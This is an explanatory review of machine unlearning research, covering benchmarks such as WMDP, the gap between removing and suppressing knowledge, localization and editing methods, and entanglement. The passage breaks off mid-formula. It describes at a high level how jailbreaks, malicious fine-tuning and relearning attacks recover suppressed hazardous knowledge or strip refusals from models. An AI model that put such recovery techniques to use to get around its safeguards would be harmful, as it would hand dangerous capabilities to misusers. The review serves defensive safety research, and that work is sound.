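# Whether Harmful Knowledge Can Be Removed from a Language Model, and the Case for Partial Removal

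## What removing knowledge from a language model means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Some of that text would help a reader build a weapon or break into a computer network, and developers would prefer a finished model without that knowledge. Machine unlearning is the field of research that tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the field to a privacy rule, the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. Companies could delete a person's data from a database, but they had no comparable way to remove it from a model that had already learned from it.

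### Weights, layers and training

A language model turns each word or fragment of a word (a token) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its own numbers, called weights. The results that each layer passes to the next are called activations. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while activations exist only while the model is processing a text. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process for the next one.

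Saying that a model knows a fact means that its weights are set to make the right answer the most likely output, not that it stores the fact in a list. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of France, its weights make "Paris" the most likely next word.

The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, developers start from random numbers, run the model over a very large body of text, and after each passage adjust every weight slightly so that the words that came next become more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as polite answers or a company's own documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their longest fine-tuning runs used about 300 million tokens, or one for every 1,800 in pretraining.

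### Harmful knowledge and its proxies

In this field, harmful knowledge means facts and skills in a model that would materially help someone cause serious harm. By 2025 the largest developers were warning about it in their release documents, which O'Brien and colleagues collect. Google DeepMind expected that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might give novices dangerous help within months. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

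Developers usually protect against misuse through output training, which teaches the model to refuse or to answer safely but doesn't remove what it knows. Users get around this with jailbreaks, prompts worded to avoid triggering a refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbroken model can't reveal dangerous knowledge it lacks.

Checking that the knowledge is gone requires a test, but a public exam on how to make weapons would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about nearby material. The first version of their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. They sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, ranging from the biology that every school teaches to something like a recipe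 for smallpox. The questions come from the middle level, which contains precursors, neighbors and components of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. One question is about which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know.

Li and colleagues had one useful check on the proxy. During the writing, experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the team kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, though the check covered only those two models and one unlearning method. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help someone build a weapon, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since building a weapon also takes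 the ability to put facts together in the right order.

Models can also earn some of the score through test-taking strategies. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made a stricter set of 868 questions by discarding every one that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

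### Facts, skills and tendencies

Most of this research concerns facts, which are the easiest thing to test. Skills are harder to define, but Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that they also depend on information. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and current models write recursive functions from patterns they have seen. On this view, a developer could in principle remove a skill by removing the information it depends on. Skill removal is harder to test, because a model trained on some skill-based questions may improve on the rest without ever having contained the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore excluded such questions from the test set they built from WMDP for *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*.

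A tendency is something a model is disposed to do, such as insulting, flattering or deceiving people, and it need not involve any special information. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on unlearning research, treats erasing tendencies such as deceptiveness and power-seeking as a more valuable goal than erasing facts, but warns that tendencies may be harder to separate from a model's general abilities. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give some evidence that removing knowledge and removing tendencies require different methods. On four open models, an unlearning objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24%. Success in making a model less toxic is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of virology can be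 removed from it.

Refusing is also a tendency. Atil and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the training after pretraining considerably changes a model's internal signals for refusal but leaves the places where it stores facts largely unchanged.

### Removal, suppression and refusal

Removal means that the weights no longer carry the information, so no attack on them can recover it. Suppression leaves the information in the weights but stops the model from expressing it in ordinary use. The most familiar kind is refusal, but a model can also suppress a fact by giving a wrong answer or producing gibberish. Liu describes a version that requires no training, in which the developer instructs the model to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter. This works best when the weights hold a lot of information about the subject, because the model needs that information to identify what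 to avoid.

Researchers use "unlearning" for all of these, and also for some uses of model editing, which makes small changes to chosen weights to alter or erase specific facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that this usage is too loose. They would use the word only for deleting a precisely specified part of the training data, and would judge success against a model retrained from scratch on everything else. By that standard, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, not unlearning. They are right that the comparison with a retrained model matters, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect forgetting score, while a properly retrained model might still get some answers partly right.

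The retrained model is also an imperfect target for removing weapons knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining without a document guarantees only that this document had no influence. The new model can still generalize from the remaining data, and may produce a deleted phone number because it has seen other phone numbers. If a laboratory protocol appears in a textbook, a review article and a forum post, retraining without the textbook would satisfy a publisher who asked for its removal but leave the protocol in the model. Privacy and copyright claims usually concern particular data, but a developer worried about weapons wants the information removed, whatever its source.

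A developer who wants a model to unlearn a subject collects a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what the method should leave unaffected.

### A test for removal

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact definition. Take a question with answer Y. Let θ be the model's weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after an unlearning process U. The process has fully removed the information if and only if

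I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits someone learns about Y by examining the weights. It equals their uncertainty about Y beforehand minus their uncertainty afterward.

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct year) or 1949. Suppose two histories differ only in this year. In each, a developer trains a model on what people wrote and then applies the same unlearning process. An examiner receives the weights from one history, chosen by a fair coin toss, and so starts with exactly one bit of uncertainty about the year. If the process removed the information, the examiner can still do no better than guess after inspecting the weights. The weights will vary between training runs, because training involves chance, but that variation will not depend on the year. If the examiner can always name the right year,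 the weights carry the full bit. If the examiner is right nine times out of ten in each history, they carry at least 0.53 of a bit.

Now suppose the developer has trained the model to refuse the question. The model gives the same apology in both histories, so a transcript of the conversation contains no information about the year. The weights may still contain all of it, because refusal training changes how the model responds to the question and need not change whatever in the weights distinguishes 1948 from 1949.

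A model that reliably names the wrong year scores zero on this question but still reveals the full bit of information to anyone who notices the pattern. Roger makes the same point about a model in which someone has replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, since an attacker can swap the answers back. The target score is therefore chance, which is 50% here and 25% on a WMDP question. Even a chance score measures only the model's output, and information may remain in its activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalizes this difference by dividing a model into a backbone, which computes the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can leave very little of the information visible in the output, but the amount left in the activations depends only on the backbone.

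The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer by guessing. Anyone with a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is, for example, can rule out a founding date a million years ago. Researchers also can't rerun history with a different founding year, so they have to estimate the quantity indirectly, for instance by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

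It does handle one case that an ordinary quiz would miss. Suppose a model has lost the founding year but still holds the fact that the organization turned fifty in 1998. The model still contains the information, because in the other history the anniversary would have fallen in 1999. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that supposedly forgotten facts can often be recovered this way, through several steps of reasoning over related knowledge.

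Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal, and that making the information hard enough to reach might suffice. They still prefer removal as the standard because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure, and researchers have overestimated it before.

### What an attacker can reach

How hard the knowledge must be to recover depends on what an attacker can do with the model. Most people can only send prompts, while the developer keeps the weights and can monitor traffic and screen inputs and outputs. Testing with prompts, including jailbreaks, supports little more than the claim that the model does not express the knowledge under the prompts tried, since the next jailbreak may work.

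Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload examples and use the adapted model without ever holding its weights. A malicious customer could use this to train away the model's refusals or to restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, which researchers call relearning. Testing a safeguard against such a customer requires fine-tuning the unlearned model and then measuring it again, which shows whether a given amount of training restores the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

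Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Attackers can read its activations, change any weight, and keep trying indefinitely without being monitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards for these models therefore need tamper resistance, which is measured by how much fine-tuning or other change to the weights they survive. Only this kind of access really tests a claim that knowledge has been removed, and even then the evidence consists of failed attacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks removal methods on a scale. At the lowest level, the model only stops producing the forbidden text under standard prompts. At the highest, it matches a model that never saw the data to be forgotten, and it withstands attackers with full access to the weights. The survey describes reaching the highest level as an open challenge for large models.

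A chance score on WMDP under ordinary prompts is decent evidence that a casual chatbot user can't get the harmful knowledge from the model, but hardly any evidence that someone who has downloaded the weights can't.

### The argument for partial removal

One argument starts from the claim that a model's knowledge of a subject like virology is distributed across many weights and layers, and entangled with knowledge of harmless biology that uses the same ones. Erasing all of it would then mean finding and removing every trace without wrecking the rest, which is impractical. On this view, developers should aim for partial removal, which means reducing how much harmful knowledge the model holds or making that knowledge harder to recover, without claiming that none is left. They should rely on output training for whatever remains.

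Bogen and colleagues hold that there is no way to cleanly locate and delete a specific piece of information in a model's weights, and they expect unlearning to have only limited benefits. Barez, Fu and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that a model might regain a deleted capability, such as the ability to make a toxic chemical, by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

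But these steps do not necessarily follow from one another. Knowledge could be spread over a million weights and still be erasable if some method could find it. The claim that erasure is impractical also concerns models that have already learned the material. A developer who removes dangerous documents before pretraining, a method called data filtering, never has to erase what they contain. Deeb and Roger dismissed data filtering as impractical in 2024, and a year later O'Brien and colleagues used it on their research models. The final recommendation also assumes that partial removal provides some protection that an attacker cannot easily undo. If a short round of fine-tuning restores all the knowledge, partial removal provides very little protection against anyone able to fine-tune the model.

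## How knowledge is spread across a model's layers

The argument for partial removal combines the claims that harmful knowledge is spread over many weights and layers and that it is entangled with harmless knowledge.

A fact can be spread across many weights without being entangled with other knowledge, and the reverse is also possible. A developer with a complete list of the weights involved could cleanly erase even a widely spread fact, provided those weights did nothing else. But if a harmful fact shared one row of one matrix with forty harmless facts, the developer might know exactly where it was and still have no way to remove it without damaging the others. Spread makes a fact harder to find, while entanglement makes removing it more damaging, so each needs its own evidence.

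### Feed-forward layers as memories

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that after "The Space Needle is in the city of" the model can draw on "Needle" when it predicts the next word. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, then processes each token's list of numbers separately. In its simplest form it consists of two large matrices, which many researchers interpret as a memory made of keys and values:

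output(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that arrives for one token. Each key kᵢ is a row of the first matrix, and kᵢ · x is large when x resembles that key. The function f turns this match into a weight, which is usually close to zero when the match is poor. Each value vᵢ is a column of the second matrix. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and sums the results, and the model adds the total to x before the next layer. For example, one key might match mentions of the Space Needle, and its value might push x toward "Seattle".

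A model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each has 65,536 pairs in total. Each layer's output is a sum over its pairs, so a fact could be stored in one pair or spread over several thousand. A fact could also be spread across several layers, because they all add to the same running total. The key-value view therefore suggests where to look for facts but doesn't show how widely each one is spread.

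Knowledge of some concepts seems to be concentrated in a small part of a model's weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies "concept vectors", each encoding a concrete concept, in the weights of two open models and collects hundreds of them into a benchmark. Directly deleting these vectors removed the associated knowledge, whereas existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors. The benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found a vector, so it doesn't measure how common such concepts are.

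### Causal tracing

The best-known way to look for a particular fact is causal tracing. It corrupts the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then repairs the computation at one point at a time to see which repair brings the answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations at every token and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
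2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer replace the activation with the one saved in step 1. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record how much of the probability comes back, and repeat for every token and layer.

The tracing effect at token t and layer ℓ is

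effect(t, ℓ) = p(o | s*, r, v(t,ℓ)) − p(o | s*, r)

where o is the correct answer, s* is the noisy subject, r is the rest of the prompt, and v(t,ℓ) is the restored activation. Dividing by the total drop, p(o | s, r) − p(o | s*, r), puts the effect on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the result would be 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5. In practice, researchers restore several neighboring layers together, because a single one often has little effect. Hase and colleagues used five.

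Causal tracing works on activations. A high score at one point in the computation shows that information about the answer has reached that point, but the weights that supplied it may be in an earlier layer.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. The leading editing methods of the time changed layers 4 to 9 because tracing effects were largest, on average, in the early layers. But results varied widely between facts, and many appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

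They then tested whether an edit works better in the layers where tracing places the fact. Their main editing method was ROME, which replaces a fact by making a small calculated change to one feed-forward matrix. They applied it to each fact at nine layers and measured how much it raised the probability of a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

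The 0.1% figure makes tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The broader tests are more convincing. Across five editing tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than another 3.2%. Tracing also did not help much with erasure, the task in which the edit lowered the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one.

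This surprised researchers because ROME's designers had used tracing to choose its default layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the running total, so an edit can succeed far from where the fact is stored. This would also explain why we can learn little about removal from the result. Their erasure task measured the probability of the true answer, which an edit can reduce by suppressing the fact, and they did not test whether the original information was still in the weights.

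A successful edit is also poor evidence that its location matters. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. With a standard edit, these heads worked much better than random ones. But when they searched for the best edit at each location, random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They then tested 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five were equally effective. This result may not carry over to facts, since truthfulness is a tendency, but it shows that a behavior can seem localized only because the edit was weak.

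In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the GPT-J study's question about unlearning. Localized unlearning changes only selected weights, in the hope of removing the target knowledge and sparing everything else. In controlled experiments, they found that identifying and modifying specific weights did not reliably remove knowledge, as the approach assumes it will. Like the GPT-J result, this could mean either that the knowledge has no useful location or that the methods select the wrong weights.

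### Planting knowledge in known weights

Comparing two localization methods can't show that either is correct, because they may agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored before training the model on them.

They further trained two open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They split the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were all the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. A passage about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups made up the forget set and the other three made up the retain set. The facts to forget were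 therefore stored in 15% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through nearly every layer.

Boglioni and colleagues then ran several unlearning methods and checked which weights each had changed. Their localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's 15% shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance at finding the right weights, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They measured change in several ways, including its size and whether it reversed what the planting had done, and used each method's most favorable result.

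They compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which receives the list of planted weights and may change only those. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | How it chooses weights | Localization score | Address tokens still correct | Leaks after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Edits early and middle layers, following earlier tracing work | 0.500 | 63.2% | Large share of profiles |
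| MemFlex | Uses gradients to find where forget and retain examples differ | 0.500 | 36.8% | Large share of profiles |
| SimNPO | Trains against the forget set without choosing a location | 0.515 | 17.7% | Some profiles |
| OracleGrad | Receives the planted weights | 0.915 | 1.6% | Fewest profiles |

The localization scores varied little across four kinds of personal data and both model sizes. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored at chance, although both are designed to target particular parts of a model. SimNPO suppressed most of the answers, but its localization score never exceeded 0.516. It also lowered the larger model's score on a broad general-knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered that score by more than 1.5 points.

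The last column comes from an attack that fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal data about other people and then prompted it 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten profiles. A profile counted as leaked if the right answer appeared even once. OracleGrad generally resisted the attack best, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Even OracleGrad leaked some email addresses, and in the larger model they were largely the same ones that SimNPO leaked. Boglioni and colleagues suspect that some profiles are hard to unlearn.

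The comparison is not perfectly clean, because OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different training objectives. But OracleGrad's objective is older and simpler, so it is unlikely to explain the method's lead. OracleGrad probably did better because it was given the location of the planted knowledge. It removed most of that knowledge with little other damage to the model, even though the knowledge was spread across almost all the layers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that spread alone makes erasure impractical.

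The training procedure created these sharp boundaries, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training produces them too. The procedure also kept the forget and retain profiles in separate weights, which removed one of the main sources of entanglement. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places.

### When harmful and harmless knowledge overlap

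One reason to expect entanglement is that a model has to represent far more things than can each have a direction at right angles to all the others. If its activations are lists of 1,024 numbers, for example, there are only 1,024 such directions. Neural networks therefore use directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition.

In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this overlap between pairs of entities, such as people or brands. They put both names into the same set of prompts, average the activations at each layer, and adjust for the similarity that all activations share. They call two entities superposed if the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors reaches 0.9 in any layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At 0.9, erasing one direction completely would leave the other with about 44%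 of its length (√(1 − 0.9²)). Removing one entity can therefore damage what the model knows about another, even when the two have no obvious connection in meaning.

Until recently, researchers had only indirect evidence that entanglement makes unlearning harder. They had varied the data or the unlearning method while using the same model, so they could not isolate the effect of the model's own structure. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which was biology. They used a procedure that confines biology to a small set of weights, and increased the share of training steps that used it from none in the first model to all in the sixth. Models trained with more of these steps had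 activations for biology that were further from their activations for other subjects.

They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times lower in the least entangled models than in the most entangled one. One of these was RMU, which was introduced with WMDP and scrambles a model's activations on the forget set. With the third method, the damage was only 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were damaged more than distant subjects, but under two of the methods this damage was also lower in the less entangled models.

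This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning harder. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. Localization is a likely one, since the procedure pushes biology knowledge into a few chosen weights. The unlearning methods did not use any information about which weights those were, but they may still have worked better because the knowledge was concentrated there. The experiment also measured how well the models predicted text after unlearning, not whether the biology knowledge could be recovered.

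### Evidence that knowledge concentrates

Other work suggests that knowledge from ordinary training is far from evenly spread. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, fine-tune a model on the material to be forgotten and record how the weights in each layer change. They call a layer's share of the total change its task energy:

E(ℓ) = ‖T(ℓ)‖ / Σⱼ ‖T(j)‖

T(ℓ) is the matrix of changes in layer ℓ, and the bars stand for its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If a task affected 80 layers equally, each would have an energy of 1/80. QR-Erase subtracts the part of the change that is specific to the forget set, and its localized version does this only in layers with at least average energy.

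Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic from Llama-3-70B while preserving its performance on MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems. Subtracting the change in every layer reduced arithmetic accuracy from 99.5% to 81.3%. Subtracting it only in high-energy layers reduced arithmetic accuracy to 20.3% and left the MATH score at 48.1%, compared with 50.5% for the original model. An earlier method that calculates the subtraction differently improved by almost the same amount when they restricted it in the same way.

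The effect is large but odd, because the localized version makes only some of the full version's changes yet lowers arithmetic accuracy far more. The changes in low-energy layers must somehow counteract the others, which fits poorly with the simple view that each layer holds a certain amount of arithmetic knowledge and subtraction removes it. Task energy also measures where fine-tuning would alter the model, which may not be where the knowledge is already stored. Suppressing the knowledge without removing it would also lower accuracy on arithmetic questions.

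Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, use gradients instead. For each layer, they calculate how strongly the model's error on the forget set responds to small changes in that layer's weights:

K(ℓ) = average over the forget set of ‖∇L(ℓ)‖₁

The term inside the bars is the gradient of the error L with respect to the weights in layer ℓ, and the bars denote the sum of its absolute values. They call K(ℓ) the layer's knowledge density. Their method groups neighboring layers into blocks and selects the densest ones. It then puts each selected block back into the original model and runs unlearning on that block while the other layers stay frozen, so that training can't change those layers to hide the answer.

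They tested the method on WMDP questions with Llama-3-8B, then attacked the model by retraining it on some of the forgotten questions and testing it on others. Accuracy after the attack was 38.8%, compared with 62.4% for a standard method that raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Finding the right layers can explain only part of this improvement, because the standard method also lacks the reinsertion step. In a separate comparison, choosing blocks by density produced more forgetting than choosing those nearest the input, choosing those nearest the output, or treating all blocks equally.

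The density measure is at best a rough guide to where knowledge is. It rises sharply in the last two layers, which Guo, Wen and colleagues exclude because they suspect the rise reflects those layers' role in producing output. They may well be right, but the measure still needs correcting where it is highest.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that location can matter for naturally learned facts. The experiments used three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two stages. In the lookup stage, certain feed-forward layers add information about the sport to the activations for the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, other parts of the model pick out that information and turn it into an answer.

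To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport the model gave for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits in parts of the model chosen by causal tracing, with the same number of trainable weights. Finally, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half.

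As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back in models edited using causal tracing, compared with only about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. The classifier results may explain the difference. The early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, but this signal was much weaker after edits at the lookup layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to select the extraction stage because it measures how much each part of a model affects the output. Editing that stage can change the answer while leaving the stored fact in place.

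This offers a good explanation for the failures of localization on GPT-J. Those experiments tested a method that may be better at finding where a model expresses a fact than where it looks the fact up. But the evidence is narrow, because the retraining comparison rests on a single task in which the answer is one of three sports. The researchers could not use the comparison for their other tasks, where the facts came back either too easily or hardly at all, whichever layers they had edited.

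### Is the obstacle spread or an unknown location?

Good evidence supports a weak version of the claim that knowledge from ordinary pretraining is distributed. Signs of a fact appear in the activations of many layers, these signs are strongest in different places for different facts, and an edit at almost any layer can override the answer. The stronger claim, that facts have no location a developer could use, has much less support, and the experiment with athletes counts against it. Most of this evidence concerns short facts about a single subject. Of these localization studies, only the one on knowledge density tested questions related to weapons. Nobody has mapped knowledge of something like a laboratory procedure, which would draw on many facts and skills.

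Removal therefore seems to fail because methods can't find the weights that store the knowledge, rather than because the knowledge is spread out. OracleGrad could erase facts scattered across 15% of the eligible weights because it had a list of those weights, while methods without the list changed weights almost at random. Developers have no such list for the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining, and couldn't check one if they had it. This is a serious obstacle, but it is a limit of current methods that better interpretability research could reduce.

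Entanglement is harder to get around, since even a perfect map would not separate two facts that depend on the same weights. But training can change how entangled a model's knowledge is. Wybitul and colleagues trained the six Wikipedia models on the same text and varied only the training method, and the collateral damage differed by a factor of four.

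## How editing and unlearning methods change a trained model

A developer who doesn't know where a finished model stores its knowledge could retrain it without the harmful documents. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) classes this as exact unlearning. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and the cheaper methods are all approximate. Model editing calculates a change to a few matrices directly from the fact that the developer wants to replace. Unlearning methods train the model further on a forget set and a retain set, and they differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimizes.

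### Rewriting a single fact

ROME, the editing method that Hase and colleagues tested on GPT-J, changes the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, W, which returns a value when multiplied by a key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) illustrates the method with an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Run 50 short random texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model. Average the numbers that reach W at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k*.
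2. Search for an output vector that would make "Paris" the likely answer, while keeping the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. This vector is the new value, v*. No weights have changed yet.
3. Change W so that k* retrieves v*.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value W currently returns for the key k*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys commonly point in. Its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many other keys use. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, so the update is called rank-one.

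Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, but the edit also shifts the value for any other key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and all keys have length 1, the value for a key with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to k* shifts 60% as much as the value for k* does. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore alter the model's output about other Seattle landmarks.

The 2022 experiments measured this on CounterFact, a test set of false replacement facts, making one edit at a time. In the edited GPT-J, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts made the false answer more probable every time, but it reduced the figure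 for related subjects to 10.3%.

### Thousands of edits

MEMIT extends the idea to many facts at once, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it as the representative editing method. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculate the change to each matrix as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gap between the wanted and current values for each fact. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. In GPT-J the method spreads the edit over layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. The method must recalculate the keys at each step because every change alters the input to later layers.

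After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time when edited with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time when edited with ROME, one fact after another. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

These edits went in as one batch. When developers edit the same model repeatedly, the damage accumulates: *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that both methods gradually overwrite earlier edits and neighboring facts, although MEMIT loses almost three times fewer edits than ROME. AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by restricting where an edit can go. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. They then build a matrix P that projects any change onto those directions, so that

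(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The protected keys return the same values as before, however large Δ is. The update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

In practice the protection is partial. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with this method, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. But the share of related facts that stayed intact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the keys of closely related subjects probably share directions with the edited ones.

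Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, reproduced these results and then kept editing:

| Edits | Llama-3-8B: new answer ahead | Llama-3-8B: related facts intact | GPT-J: new answer ahead | GPT-J: related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

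Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no preference between them would score about 50%, close to the figures at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the strange rebound at 10,000 edits is an artifact of the evaluation. Other damage is clearer. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and its refusals became less accurate after about 5,000. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their feed-forward layers are built differently.

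Editing is poorly suited to removing harmful knowledge, even when it works. The developer has to write out each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and supply a replacement. Virology contains far more than 5,000 facts, and a laboratory procedure doesn't fit the subject-relation-object form. Unlearning methods need only a collection of text on the topic.

### Training against the forget set

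The simplest unlearning loss is gradient difference:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

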